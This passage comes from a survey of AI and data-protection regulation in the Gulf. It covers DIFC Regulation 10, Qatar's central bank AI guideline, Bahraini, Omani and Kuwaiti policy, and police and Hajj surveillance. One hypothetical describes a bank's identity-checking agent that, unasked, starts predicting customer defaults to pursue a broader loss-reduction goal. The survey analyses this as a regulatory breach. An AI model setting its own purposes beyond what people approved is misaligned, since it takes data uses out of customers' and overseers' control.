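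The boundary also matters when data leaves the zone. DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) list the places that the Commissioner considers to have adequate data protection. The list includes California, Colombia and Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, but not the UAE itself, where nobody yet enforces the federal data protection law against private companies. A bank in the zone may therefore need the same contractual safeguards to send a customer's file to an office a few streets outside it as it would to send the file to a country with weak privacy laws.

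### Who answers for a system

Regulation 10 covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to a program that prices bonds without using information about individuals. It defines a "System" as a machine-based system that works autonomously or semi-autonomously, can process personal data, and generates output from it. The system may process the data for purposes that people set, purposes it sets itself, or both. The official guidance excludes software that people control deterministically, so Regulation 10 doesn't cover a formula that rejects every applicant below a fixed income, although the zone's general rules on automated decisions may still apply. An agent that reads bank statements and assesses the applicant is covered.

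Ordinary data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. This division works badly if a system can choose some of its own purposes, because the company using it might argue that nobody made the choice, so there is no controller.

Regulation 10 prevents this argument by defining three roles without asking who chose the purposes:

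- The **Deployer** is the person or company under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit the system operates. Anyone who receives the benefit of its output also counts. The regulation treats the Deployer as a controller.
- The **Operator** is a provider that runs or supervises the system for a Deployer and on its instructions. The regulation treats the Operator as a processor.
- A **Provider** develops a system, or has someone else develop it, in order to make it available to others.

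In the guidance, the DIFC compares an autonomous system to an employee. It says the Deployer should be liable for the system's actions much as it would be for an employee's, and should keep the system within limits that people have set. The Saudi and UAE civil codes make superiors liable only for human subordinates, so this comparison fills a gap, though only for the handling of personal data.

The definition of a Deployer may be too broad. An investor who buys a bank's loans benefits from the output of the agent that screened the borrowers, and could count as a second Deployer without ever having seen the software. Read literally, the definition could even cover a borrower whose loan the agent approved, although the law's exemption for purely personal activity should protect most individuals. A court would probably look for a closer connection to the system than profit alone.

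### When a system sets its own purposes

Suppose a bank uses an agent to check whether customers' identity documents are genuine. The agent later starts using the documents to predict which customers will miss payments, because this helps it follow a broader instruction to reduce losses. Although nobody at the bank asked for the predictions, the bank is responsible for them as the Deployer under Regulation 10, because the agent works under its authority and for its benefit.

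The regulation also requires that any purpose a system defines itself be based on principles and stay within constraints that people have set. The bank must describe those principles and constraints to users in advance. If the predictions fall outside them, the bank has breached the regulation even if the predictions are accurate.

According to the guidance, people must "hard code" the principles so that the system cannot change them. This is difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model, which may follow a written instruction most of the time but occasionally ignore it. An instruction not to predict missed payments is therefore hardly a hard-coded limit. Access controls fit the requirement better because an agent that has no access to repayment records and cannot write to the lending system will have trouble acting on a new purpose, whatever it infers from its instructions.

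### Notices, evidence and design

If an application or website uses a system to process personal data, the Deployer or Operator must give users a notice when they first use the service. The notice must describe the purposes that people have defined for the system, any ability the system has to define others, its output and how the company uses it, the built-in safeguards, and the effect on users' rights. It must also list the codes or certifications the design is based on. A customer who applies on paper may not get this notice, because the duty covers applications and websites.

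People affected by the system can ask for evidence that it meets any audit and certification requirements. They can also ask for a risk assessment and for evidence of the mechanism that makes the system seek human help when its processing may be unfair or discriminatory. The company may redact this material only as far as necessary to protect its intellectual property, and the Commissioner can demand the full version. The company must also keep a register of what the system does, who receives the data, and whether the system only makes automated decisions.

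Every system that may affect people must follow five design concepts: ethics, fairness, transparency, security and accountability. Most of these also appear in the Saudi principles, but under the Dubai rule a breach can lead to a fine. The transparency concept is fairly demanding, since the company must be able to explain the processing in non-technical terms and support the explanation with evidence.

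### The conditions for high-risk use

Regulation 10 is strictest where a new technology materially increases the risk to people's rights. Commercial use of a system for such high-risk processing is forbidden unless four conditions are met:

1. The Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for high-risk systems.
2. The system complies with all of them.
3. It processes personal data solely for purposes that people have defined or approved.
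4. The Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

The regulation has "and" before its last condition, so a company that appoints an officer still needs the certificate. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) puts "or" there instead, which would make the rule much weaker.

Under the third condition, an agent in high-risk use may suggest a new purpose, but unlike an ordinary system, it cannot act on that purpose until a person approves it.

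The Autonomous Systems Officer resembles a data protection officer, who monitors a company's compliance with privacy law and advises on risk. The DIFC created the position before working out what the officer would do. In 2024, an expert committee was still due to help write the "job description", according to Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024). The DIFC later consulted the public on the role, according to Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*.

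Accounts of the certification scheme conflict. Waystone, a compliance firm, describes a published framework but writes as if the bodies that will issue certificates do not exist yet. In January 2026, Mayer Brown still expected the requirements later that year. Most likely, the framework existed but was too incomplete for companies to use. According to the official guidance, nobody may use a system for high-risk processing until the requirements exist, and a company cannot easily prove compliance if nobody can certify it. Half the zone's firms use AI, so some have probably decided that their systems are not high-risk, or have gone ahead without a certificate.

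### A bank buys a loan-screening agent

Suppose a bank incorporated in the zone buys an agent to screen personal loan applications. A software vendor runs the agent for the bank, using a language model from a foreign company. The agent reads each application, checks credit records and either refuses the loan or passes the file to a lending officer.

| Party | Role under Regulation 10 | How the regulation treats it |
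|---|---|---|
| The bank | Deployer | As a controller |
| The vendor, while it runs the agent | Operator | As a processor |
| The vendor, if it only sold the software | Provider | Not as a controller or processor merely for selling it |
| The foreign model company | Provider at most | The same |

Under the text of the rule, a vendor is an Operator only if it runs or supervises the system. Waystone's guide takes a useful shortcut by describing the vendor that supplies a system as the Operator and the buyer as the Deployer. If a bank installs an agent on its own servers and the vendor has no further role, the bank has nobody to share the regulatory duties with and will need better promises from the vendor in their contract.

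#### Before launch

The bank first has to decide whether the processing is high-risk. The zone's data protection law has several categories of high-risk processing, and the one for extensive automated evaluation of people closely fits loan screening. But Regulation 10 refers only to the category for new technology. The bank could argue that banks have scored borrowers by computer for decades and that an agent adds little risk. That argument would be risky for an agent that refuses people by itself, so it is safer to treat the processing as high-risk.

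The bank should then carry out a data protection impact assessment, which Waystone regards as mandatory for AI systems. Baker McKenzie's *Dubai International Financial Centre Updates Data Protection Law* (2025) reports that the maximum fine for skipping a required assessment rose from $20,000 to $50,000 in July 2025. The assessment should include tests on applicants with similar names.

The bank also needs a certificate, an Autonomous Systems Officer, a written list of approved purposes, a register and a notice in its app. Its contract with the vendor should guarantee access to logs and prompt help with complaints. If the bank is unsure whether the agent complies, it can apply to the DIFC's Regulation 10 Accelerator, a programme for testing systems against the rule. If no organisation can certify the agent, the bank could let it sort the files but have a lending officer make every decision.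 This would reduce the risk to applicants, but the agent might still fall into the high-risk category.

#### After a wrongful refusal

Suppose the agent refuses a woman because it has confused her with someone who defaulted on a car loan. She can ask the bank for the personal data it holds about her and have the mistake corrected. She can also ask for the certificate, the risk assessment and evidence of how the agent calls for human help. The mechanism for calling for help would probably have missed this mistake because the agent was confident in its answer.

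Her right to object to a decision made solely by a machine is less secure. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024), the right does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The bank would cite the loan contract. She could answer that an automatic refusal was unnecessary because a lending officer was available to read the file. Her position is weaker if she ticked a box agreeing to automated screening.

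Regulation 10 separately lets her complain to the Commissioner about the outcome. She has to identify the bank, describe what happened and state what she wants. The Commissioner can investigate, mediate or order the bank to act. The office closes most investigations within six months, and most settlements consist of an apology, the release of information or something similar. If she disagrees with the Commissioner's finding, she has 30 days to appeal to the DIFC Courts.

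She can also sue for compensation. People harmed by a breach of the zone's data protection law have had a private right to do so since 15 July 2025, alongside the complaint process, as Pinsent Masons' *DIFC data protection law update increases claims risk* (2025) explains. As controller, the bank is liable for damage from unlawful processing. The vendor is liable only if it breached a duty of its own or departed from the bank's lawful instructions, so she should normally claim against the bank first.

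The compensation may be small. If she borrows AED 500,000 elsewhere at an interest rate one percentage point higher, the extra cost is about AED 5,000 in the first year. A lawyer could easily cost more, so the complaint is more practical for most applicants. Neither route obliges the bank to lend.

Even so, she is better placed than the resident in the refused-permit case, who cannot use Regulation 10 against a federal ministry. Linklaters' *Data Protected* explains that some provisions do not apply to the zone's own authorities where compliance would materially prejudice their official functions. A café owner refused by the DIFC's licensing office might therefore have fewer rights than a customer refused by a bank in the zone.

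### The changes proposed in 2026

The DIFC consulted on amendments to the regulations from 18 June to 18 July 2026. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) finds that the amendments refine the rule without changing how it divides responsibility between Deployers and Operators.

The new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification schemes. A bank whose agent already had a respected foreign certificate might then avoid a second full assessment in Dubai. This could relieve the shortage of certifiers more quickly than building a local industry. However, a foreign certifier might never have checked an agent against the limits on self-defined purposes, because these limits are an unusual feature of the DIFC rule. The Commissioner should recognise such certificates only for the requirements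 they cover.

The amendments would also require the Autonomous Systems Officer to have more technical and regulatory expertise than an ordinary data protection officer. A company that does not need such an officer would still have to make someone internal responsible for compliance. Where no suitable code or certification exists for a system, its notice would have to describe the system's built-in privacy measures, and the Commissioner could ask for an impact assessment or convene a body to review it.

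A sixth design concept, safety, would cover physical harm as well as discrimination. A driverless taxi with cameras probably processes personal data whenever it drives through the DIFC, so its fleet company could be a Deployer there. If the taxi injured a pedestrian there, she might be able to complain that its design breached the safety concept. She would still do better to claim her medical costs under Dubai's Law No. 9, which does not require her to prove anything about data.

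The amendments do not appear to have become law. Noqta said in August that they had not yet been enacted, and there was no sign of an adoption notice by early December 2026.

### The Commissioner's record

The Commissioner can inspect companies, demand information, issue directions and impose fines. A company may object to a fine, and the Commissioner cannot collect it until the objection is resolved. If the company neither pays nor objects, the Commissioner can ask the court to order payment.

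The fines in the law's schedule ranged from $10,000 to $100,000, according to Khan and Khan (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. Noqta puts the lowest at roughly $25,000 since the July 2025 amendments. According to the official notice of a fine, its main purposes are to offset the benefit of non-compliance and promote high standards. A bank that saved $500,000 a year by doing without human reviewers would keep most of that money after paying a $100,000 fine. The Commissioner has a separate power to fine for other contraventions, so fines in a serious case may exceed the schedule's maximum.

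The published enforcement figures are old. A copy of DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* page from February 2026 lists 146 fines in 2021 and 41 in 2022. Of these 187 fines, 184 were for failing to register data processing with the Commissioner or to renew the registration. In the first half of 2023, the Commissioner's office received four complaints, opened 54 inspections and completed 24. It found four cases of minor non-compliance and no major ones.

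The page lists only two decision notices, both from 2022, before Regulation 10 existed, so no published decision concerns the rule. There could be unpublished decisions, because the zone does not routinely publish details of fines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024).

Regulation 10 had little chance to produce cases in its first two years. Waystone reported that the DIFC planned to start enforcing it in early 2026. Noqta gave 1 January 2026 as the compliance deadline and described enforcement as live by August. Companies had 28 months to prepare, a generous period but an understandable one, since the certification scheme was unfinished. If the Commissioner has still published nothing on Regulation 10 by the end of 2027, the timetable will be a less convincing explanation.

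The Commissioner's independence is also in some doubt. The president of the DIFC appoints the Commissioner after consulting the board of the DIFC Authority, the body that runs the zone. The current Commissioner, Jacques Visser, is also the authority's chief legal officer, and companies responding to the 2026 consultation were to send their comments to him in that role. His office describes itself as impartial and independent of the zone's governing bodies. The right of appeal to the DIFC Courts makes this arrangement easier to accept, but it helps only people who know that something went wrong and can afford to appeal.

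In Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, Abu Dhabi Global Market, the Commissioner enforces general data protection regulations from 2021. The maximum fine is $28 million, far above the figures in the DIFC's schedule. A bank there that used the same loan-screening agent could be fined more, but the general rules leave more room to argue about who controls a system that sets its own purposes.

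## Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman

Qatar's strictest AI rules are in finance. It enforces them through licences, whereas Dubai's financial free zone uses data protection law. Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman rely on policies and plans with no penalties of their own. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) call this approach "soft regulation" in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, a study of strategies and related policies that the six Gulf governments published between 2018 and 2024.

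### How Qatar's central bank makes AI duties binding

The Qatar Central Bank issued its AI guideline on 4 September 2024. It applies to every firm with a central bank licence that develops, buys or outsources AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Qatar*.

*From Sand to Silicon*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the Qatar Central Bank's AI guideline as binding, despite its name. A bank cannot lawfully operate in Qatar without a licence, and a licensed bank has to follow the central bank's instructions and answer its inspectors. If it refuses, the central bank can penalise it under general banking law and ultimately withdraw the licence. The central bank can therefore add duties on AI without a new statute from the emir. Saudi Arabia's AI principles are also worded as obligations, but SDAIA cannot enforce them by withdrawing a licence.

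*FALQs*, a guide for the Law Library of Congress (Al-Khalifa, 2024), explains that the board and senior management are accountable for the results of the firm's AI systems, including those that make decisions on its behalf. A director who tells the central bank that only the technology department understood the agent is admitting a failure of supervision. The firm must also create a body to oversee AI or assign that role to an existing one.

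Every AI system needs a human oversight protocol, according to Pinsent Masons' *Qatar Central Bank issues guidelines to ensure ethical use of AI*. A bank's protocol might have an employee read each refusal before it goes out, or it might only have someone check a few dozen files a month. The protection customers get will depend on which of these the central bank accepts.

The rules on suppliers are stricter. A firm that outsources any AI activity must first investigate the supplier and obtain the central bank's consent. For high-risk systems, it needs approval before it signs a purchase, licensing or outsourcing agreement. This timing is useful because a bank that has not yet signed can still insist on access to logs and help with investigations. The foreign supplier holds no Qatari licence that the central bank could revoke, so the central bank can impose requirements on it only through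 that contract.

Firms must keep a register of their AI systems and send the central bank details every year and on request. The central bank may also order tests in a sandbox (a controlled environment) before it approves a system. However, a firm can apply for an exemption from any requirement, and its customers might never learn of the exemption.

#### A loan refusal in Doha

Suppose the bank from the DIFC example were in Qatar, and the loan-screening agent run by its vendor mistook the same woman for a defaulter. The bank would first have had to decide whether the agent was high-risk. The guideline reserves that label for systems with the potential for "significant negative impact to an entity's operations or financial system", whereas the DIFC's Regulation 10 starts from risks to people's rights. A wrongful refusal costs the bank only a little lost interest, so under the guideline the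 bank could classify the agent as ordinary in good faith. Firms must disclose the criteria they use, so the central bank would have a chance to review that decision and might disagree.

The bank still needed consent to outsource the work, whatever the level of risk. It is less clear whether it needed approval if it bought the agent and ran it on its own servers. Pinsent Masons say firms must get approval before launching any new AI system, Al-Khalifa limits the duty to firms that launch one "as a provider", and Digital Policy Alert mentions approval only for high-risk systems. A cautious bank would ask the central bank before launch, since the central bank's interpretation prevails.

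The bank also had to tell the woman that she was dealing with an AI system, explain how it could affect her, and obtain her explicit consent to the risks. This duty could help the bank, because a customer who wants a loan will probably tick the box, and the bank may later argue that she accepted the risk of a mistake. A court should be slow to accept that argument, because she had no way to judge how often the agent mistook one person for another.

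If she complains, the central bank knows whom to question and can demand the records. She would still have to bring a claim under Qatar's general law to get compensation.

Some financial firms fall outside the guideline, including those licensed by the Qatar Financial Centre (QFC), a business zone with its own regulator and court. The QFC Court's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets binding rules for how litigants and lawyers use AI in its proceedings, so it would not govern a bank's loan agent. The regulator of Qatar's securities markets has announced plans for separate AI rules, according to Mondaq's *The Qatar Financial Markets Authority Announces Draft Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Use*.

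### Guidance for the rest of Qatar

Outside finance, Qatari organisations have plenty of advice on AI but few AI-specific duties, although many are already moving past trials. *Qatar accelerates shift to autonomous AI across public, private sectors* (Alagos, 2026) describes public and private institutions deploying autonomous systems.

Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency published the first of the current guidance in February 2024, a 36-page book that follows an AI system through its lifecycle (Ataullah, 2024, *NCSA launches guidelines for secure adoption and use of AI*). The book recommends that people in charge of high-impact systems be able to exercise "meaningful and effective oversight". But Mondaq's *The National Cyber Security Agency Launches Guidelines for Safe Artificial Intelligence Use* points out that organisations may choose the practices that suit them. A department could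 therefore leave out human review if it found it too expensive.

The agency has more power when personal data is involved, because it also enforces Qatar's 2016 data protection law, which allows fines of up to QAR 5 million (about $1.4 million). As in Saudi Arabia, a careless deployment is punishable only if it breaks another law.

Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) is responsible for national AI policy, with help from an AI committee that the cabinet created in 2021. MCIT's *Guidelines* page lists two sets of ethical principles, one for developing and deploying AI and another for using it. The ministry had published both by May 2025, according to Qatar News Agency's *MCIT Outlines Efforts to Establish Regulatory Ethical Frameworks for AI Use* (2025). The principles in the first set include human oversight, accountability, fairness and privacy. The Qatari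 law firm Al Ansari Associate describes this set as non-binding but a good indication of what regulators expect.

Qatar may be preparing a firmer national policy. MCIT's *Policies and Reports* page lists a National Artificial Intelligence Policy as "upcoming". At a conference in December 2025, a ministry speaker called for independent review and for ways to contest AI-based decisions, according to Qatar News Agency's *World Summit AI Ministry of Communications Highlights Importance of Public Private Sectors* (2025). The resident in the refused-permit case needs both, and a policy that required government departments to provide them would improve on the present guidance.

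Qatar keeps adding rules for particular fields. In July 2026, it published Law No. 10 of 2026 on drones, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar issues law regarding unmanned aerial vehicles (drone) regulation* (2026). On 5 December, the minister of state for international cooperation launched an ethical charter with minimum standards for AI in humanitarian work, the newspaper Al Arab (2026) reported. Only the drone law is a statute, so the government evidently legislates when it considers a machine dangerous enough.

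### Bahrain's AI bill

Bahrain considered a much harsher approach. In April 2024, its Shura Council, the appointed upper house of parliament, backed a proposal for a separate 38-article AI law. The proposal came from five members led by Ali Al Shehabi, vice-chairman of the council's human rights committee. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, called the vote unanimous, while The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse* recorded one dissent.

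Reports of the penalties are inconsistent, partly because some describe the proposal as first tabled:

- A fine of up to BD1,000 (about $2,650) for using AI to make decisions that require human intervention or assessment, according to Mariya (2024), in *Individuals exploiting AI technologies may face imprisonment and fines*.
- A fine of up to BD2,000 for programming or introducing AI in a way that violates individual freedom, invades private life or undermines social traditions, according to LexisNexis' *Bahrain* (2024).
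- A fine of BD2,000 to BD20,000, and possibly jail, for using AI to manipulate people's images or speeches, or official statements, without consent. This comes from The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain lawmakers urge caution in digital playground*, on the original text.

GDN Online also reported prison terms of at least three years, or fines of up to BD2,000 (about $5,300), but did not specify the offence. These penalties differ so much in severity that the report may have merged those for different offences.

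The first offence fits the refused permit well, because an agent refused an application that no official had read. But a prosecutor would have had to show that the decision required human assessment, and the department could have disputed this if the licensing rules did not say so. Who would have been liable is also uncertain. The official who approved the agent, the engineer who configured it and the head of the department could each have said that someone else had left the decision to the agent.

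The phrase "undermines social traditions" is more worrying because a developer cannot easily test whether a prosecutor will find an agent's output offensive to tradition, as they could test whether it confuses two names. An offence worded this way could discourage harmless uses of AI without making licensing agents any more accurate.

#### What became of it

The vote in Bahrain only sent the proposal to the government, which had six months to draft a bill and refer it to parliament, although Mariya wrote that a new law "has been approved". The government did not support the proposal. Darwish's *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives* reported that, in a letter to parliament, the government argued that existing laws already met many of the bill's aims and suggested a sandbox for testing new technologies instead. Officials also wanted more research into AI's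 effects on ethics, security and individual rights.

The government's case was reasonable for manipulated images, which laws on fraud, defamation and computer crime can often cover. It was weaker for automated decisions, because an ordinary criminal code provides little help to someone whose application a program wrongly refused. A sandbox might reveal a faulty agent before launch, but only if the department chose to take part.

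Legislators have since proposed other bills. One would allow prison terms of up to ten years for AI-related crimes and includes rules on civil liability, according to The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for ‘misusing’ AI*. The liability rules could matter more to most victims than the prison terms. The Daily Tribune's *Deepfake creators face jail, hefty fines* describes a narrower proposal to add an offence to the 2014 computer crime law for faked videos and recordings that expose people to contempt or damage a family's reputation. The penalties would be jail and fines of BD3,000 to BD10,000. GDN Online reported that Dalal Al Zayed, who chairs the Shura Council's legal committee, said Bahrain also plans a law based on the European framework and an Arab model law. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

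Bahrain has a National Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence. The Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) launched it in July 2025 on the directions of the interior minister, who chairs the ministerial committee for information technology, according to iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025). TradeArabia's *Bahrain launches national AI policy, adopts GCC ethics manual* reports that the policy emphasises compliance with existing legislation, including the Personal Data Protection Law. The 2018 law may be more useful to individuals than the policy, because it lets them ask for a human to reconsider certain fully automated assessments, such as those of their creditworthiness or conduct. If the agent refused a resident because of somebody else's fines, the resident could argue that it had judged their conduct.

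### Oman's policy without penalties

Oman consulted on a draft AI policy in August 2024. The draft would require developers to document their systems and assess the ethical and social effects before deployment. Organisations using AI would have to keep "sensitive and impactful" decisions under human control, record errors and hand over documents during official investigations. Al-Khalifa describes these as things organisations "must" do, but Decree's *Oman's National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an article on an Omani legal website, concluded that the draft would impose no concrete obligations because it would not be legally binding.

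Oman's ministry of transport, communications and information technology issued the final version of its Public Policy for Safe and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in spring 2025. The policy applies to all government bodies and private organisations that develop or use AI, according to Oman Observer's *Oman unveils new national AI safety and ethics policy* (2025).

Sources again differ on how binding Oman's policy is. DataGuidance's *Oman* (2025) describes a policy that "mandates" ethical and secure use, with continuous monitoring of compliance. Decree's *MTCIT Issues Public Policy for Ethical Use of AI* explains that the ministry issued it as a circular, outside the Official Gazette, with no fines or enforcement mechanism. Both can be right if the policy tells organisations to monitor themselves. Decree gives the better account of the policy's legal effect, because a private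 company faces no penalty merely for ignoring the circular. Government offices may feel more pressure to comply, as in Saudi Arabia.

Decree supports the light approach, arguing that AI is still developing and that early restrictions could stop Omanis from experimenting with it. This is persuasive for a start-up with a translation app, but less so for a licensing department, because its applicants cannot go to a competitor if the experiment goes badly.

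Oman's 2022 data protection law provides for fines, but it exempts public bodies that process data to carry out their legal functions. The department in the refused-permit case would therefore be exempt from the law and covered by a policy that carries no penalty. The sultan could close this gap with a royal decree, which would bind ministries as well as companies.

A later report on Oman's readiness for AI listed the policy and the data protection law among the country's strengths, according to the Oman Observer. The ministry that wrote the policy also supervised the report, so the report's praise is weak evidence that the policy works.

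### Kuwait's unfinished rules

Kuwait had no dedicated AI legislation when Khan and Khan surveyed its law in 2025. They expected new regulations once a government cloud project with Google was complete. Digital Watch's *The Kuwait National AI Strategy (2025-2028)* describes a draft strategy that aims to make the country a leader in AI innovation by 2028. Such a strategy sets goals for ministries but does not create rights that residents can enforce.

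Kuwait also divides responsibility for AI among three bodies. The Central Agency for Information Technology promotes AI across government, the Communications and Information Technology Regulatory Authority (CITRA) licenses telecom companies and oversees privacy, and a national centre handles cybersecurity. Legal 500's *Kuwait’s AI Revolution* expects the final strategy to align their roles. Until it does, someone harmed by a government AI agent may not know which body to complain to.

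In November 2025, CITRA's chairman, Khaled Al-Zamil, said the authority was updating the rules on AI to protect users and prevent misuse of data. Details would follow within a year, after workshops and consultations, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Targets AI Misuse with New Regulations* (2025). That year ended in mid-November 2026 and no final rules appear to have been issued, a delay that the National Assembly's dissolution cannot have caused.

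CITRA could move faster by adding AI duties to the licences it already issues, as Qatar's central bank has done. These duties would apply to a telecom company that uses an AI customer service agent, but not to a government licensing department, which holds no CITRA licence.

### Guidance from the Gulf Cooperation Council

The Gulf Cooperation Council's ministerial committee for e-government issued a Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use. The manual has no legal force of its own. A government has to adopt it, as Bahrain did in July 2025, and even then a breach has consequences only if national law provides them. Bahrain adopted the manual alongside a policy, so a person harmed by an AI system there could cite it as a description of good practice but not as the basis of a claim.

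The six states' attorneys general had already approved an ethics document for prosecutors' offices in October 2023. It covers the use of AI to analyse judicial and criminal databases, according to Zawya's *GCC attorneys general approve use of artificial intelligence ethics document*. Al-Khalifa calls it a significant step toward unified regulation. That description seems generous for guidance limited to one profession, although prosecutors who agree on how to use AI may find it easier to agree on shared rules later.

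A common manual could still save companies work. If all six governments wrote its wording into their procurement contracts, a supplier could prepare one set of documents for the whole region. Each government could then enforce its own contract without waiting for a regional law.

### The four states compared

These AI instruments would give the pedestrian in the taxi collision little help. She could still claim against the fleet company, because all four states have civil code rules on dangerous things in a person's custody, broadly like those in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The table covers only the AI instruments.

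| State | Main instrument | Binding? | Named responsible party | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar: central bank licensees | AI Guideline (2024) | Yes | Board and senior management | Refusal of approval; the central bank's general powers over licensees |
| Qatar: other organisations | Cybersecurity and ethics guidelines | No | No specific officeholder | None of their own |
| Bahrain | National AI policy (2025) and the Gulf ethics manual | Not as legislation | No specific officeholder | None of their own; existing laws apply |
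| Kuwait | Draft AI strategy for 2025–2028 | No | None | None |
| Oman | Public policy on safe and ethical AI (2025) | No | Organisations that develop or use AI, in general terms | None |

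## Police and military systems

The state buys police and military AI systems, uses them and judges whether they worked, whereas Qatar's central bank supervises AI that other institutions run. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both written security exemptions into their data protection laws, which could otherwise give people a way to question police and military systems.

### Facial recognition in Dubai

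Dubai Police launched a camera programme called Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", in 2018. OpenGov Asia reported that its committee included the State Security Agency, the telecommunications regulator, the municipality and other government bodies. The police presented the programme as a way to make life safer for citizens, residents and visitors.

The most specific published result is from Oyoon's first year. In March 2019, a police official said that automatic facial recognition had helped arrest 319 suspects in 2018, according to Gulf News' *How Dubai's AI cameras helped arrest 319 suspects last year*. The cameras covered tourist destinations, public transport and traffic, and sent live video to a command centre. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* says there are more than 5,000 cameras and that the system also tracks vehicles and analyses behaviour. Deccan Herald's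 *AI, brain scans and cameras* says Oyoon can identify anyone who passes, so it may not be limited to people on a watch list.

The software flags people, and officers make the arrests. Biometric Update's *Dubai police turn to AI and biometrics for crime prevention* describes a 2017 plan for the system to send information about a suspect to the duty officer. *UAE AI Surveillance Model Moves from Cameras to Command Intelligence*, an article from the security trade fair Milipol, describes Oyoon and Abu Dhabi's separate Falcon Eye system as producing alerts for police to act on. One planned function might work without an officer. The National's *Cameras with facial recognition software will identify wrongdoers in Dubai* reported that the cameras would play spoken warnings to people the software flagged for a suspected crime such as theft.

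None of these accounts mentions a rule on what an officer must check before stopping someone. An officer who compares the two photographs and asks for an identity card could clear up a false match in minutes. If the officer arrests the person first and leaves the checks to the police station, an innocent person could spend a night in a cell because of the same mistake. Both procedures have a "human in the loop", so readers can learn little from that phrase about how well the police protect people from the software's errors.

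The 319 arrests don't reveal the error rate either. Suppose the cameras compare 500,000 faces a day with a watch list and wrongly match one face in every 100,000. Over a year, the number of false alerts would be

*500,000 ÷ 100,000 × 365 = 1,825*

If only the alerts that led to the 319 arrests were correct, about 15% of all alerts would be correct, even though the software misjudged only one face in 100,000. These inputs are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. Dubai Police could settle the question without exposing anyone on the watch list by publishing how many alerts the system produced, how many people officers stopped and how many they let go.

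The programme's critics would object even if the system were accurate, because a system that can identify criminals can identify dissidents just as easily. BuzzFeed News quoted Sarah Aoun, a technologist who works with human rights activists, who called the programme "absolutely terrifying" in a place where people go to jail for what they say. According to human rights groups and media reports cited in the article, the UAE has used phone-hacking software to spy on hundreds of dissidents, journalists and suspected criminals. This evidence concerns phones, so it does not establish that the police have used Oyoon against dissidents. But the worry is hard to dismiss because the State Security Agency has a seat on the committee.

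The UAE has also announced plans to use AI to find patterns that suggest a crime is about to happen, with prosecutors helping to design the algorithms, according to the Oxford institute. Prosecutors' knowledge of what evidence a court will need should help with the design, but a prosecutor who worked on an algorithm might be reluctant to tell a judge that it had identified the wrong person.

Some announced systems may not be in regular use. In October 2023, Dubai Police exhibited a self-driving patrol vehicle with facial recognition at a technology fair, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police Boost Residential Security with Self-Driving Patrols*. The vehicle travels at 5 to 7 kilometres per hour and is intended to monitor residential areas.

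### Crowd monitoring at the Hajj

Saudi Arabia has an unusually good reason to monitor crowds. More than a million people gather in and around Mecca for the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage. In 2015, a crush at nearby Mina killed at least 769 people by the official count and more than 2,000 by news agencies' tallies.

SDAIA and the Interior Ministry developed two of the main Hajj platforms, Baseer and Sawaher. SDAIA says its Hajj systems improve crowd flow, support emergency services, help with transport and assist pilgrims in several languages, according to Al Arabiya's *How Saudi Arabia is using AI to transform the Hajj experience* (2026). Iskandarani reported in *Saudis use AI, drones and thousands of cameras* (2025) that officials use AI to monitor footage from more than 15,000 cameras for abnormal movement and to predict bottlenecks. Sawaher alone has more than 5,000 cameras at 80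 locations, with 16 algorithms and more than 600 operators, according to HSE Review's *Saudi Arabia leverages advanced technologies for pilgrim safety*.

Sawaher estimates crowd density and size, an SDAIA spokesman said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Expands Use of AI to Serve Hajj Pilgrims*. In a separate traffic control room in Mecca, about a dozen staff watch screens and zoom in on crowd movements around the holy sites, the Oman Observer reported. Neither account suggests that a program closes roads or turns back pilgrims by itself, though neither specifies who must approve such an order.

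A false alarm at the Hajj usually takes a minute of an operator's time or sends some pilgrims on a longer walk, while a missed surge could kill hundreds of people. It therefore makes sense to set a crowd system to raise the alarm early and often, and to set a face-matching system that leads to arrests to flag fewer people, even if it misses some matches. SDAIA reports neither false alarms nor missed surges in these descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell how it has weighed one against the other. A Hajj without a crush is encouraging but does not prove that the system works, because wider bridges, timed entry and experienced stewards also prevent crushes.

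Cameras can count a crowd without identifying anyone, but SDAIA's spokesman described Sawaher as a system for security surveillance cameras, and the authority's operations centre in Mecca works all year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA*. A pilgrim might reasonably want to know whether the cameras also identify faces, how long the footage is kept and which agencies can search it.

SDAIA's ethics principles rule out using AI for large-scale surveillance. SDAIA could argue that crowd safety is a different purpose, which seems right when AI is used to measure crowd density. The argument is weaker if the Interior Ministry can search the same footage for individuals.

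### What the security exemptions remove

The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) exempts the police on more than one ground. Article 2 excludes government data, government entities that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. The second exclusion covers police forces as government entities, and the third covers the personal data they hold as security authorities.

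The table lists what the law requires of a private company that it covers. The police owe none of it under this law.

| Protection | What a private company must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
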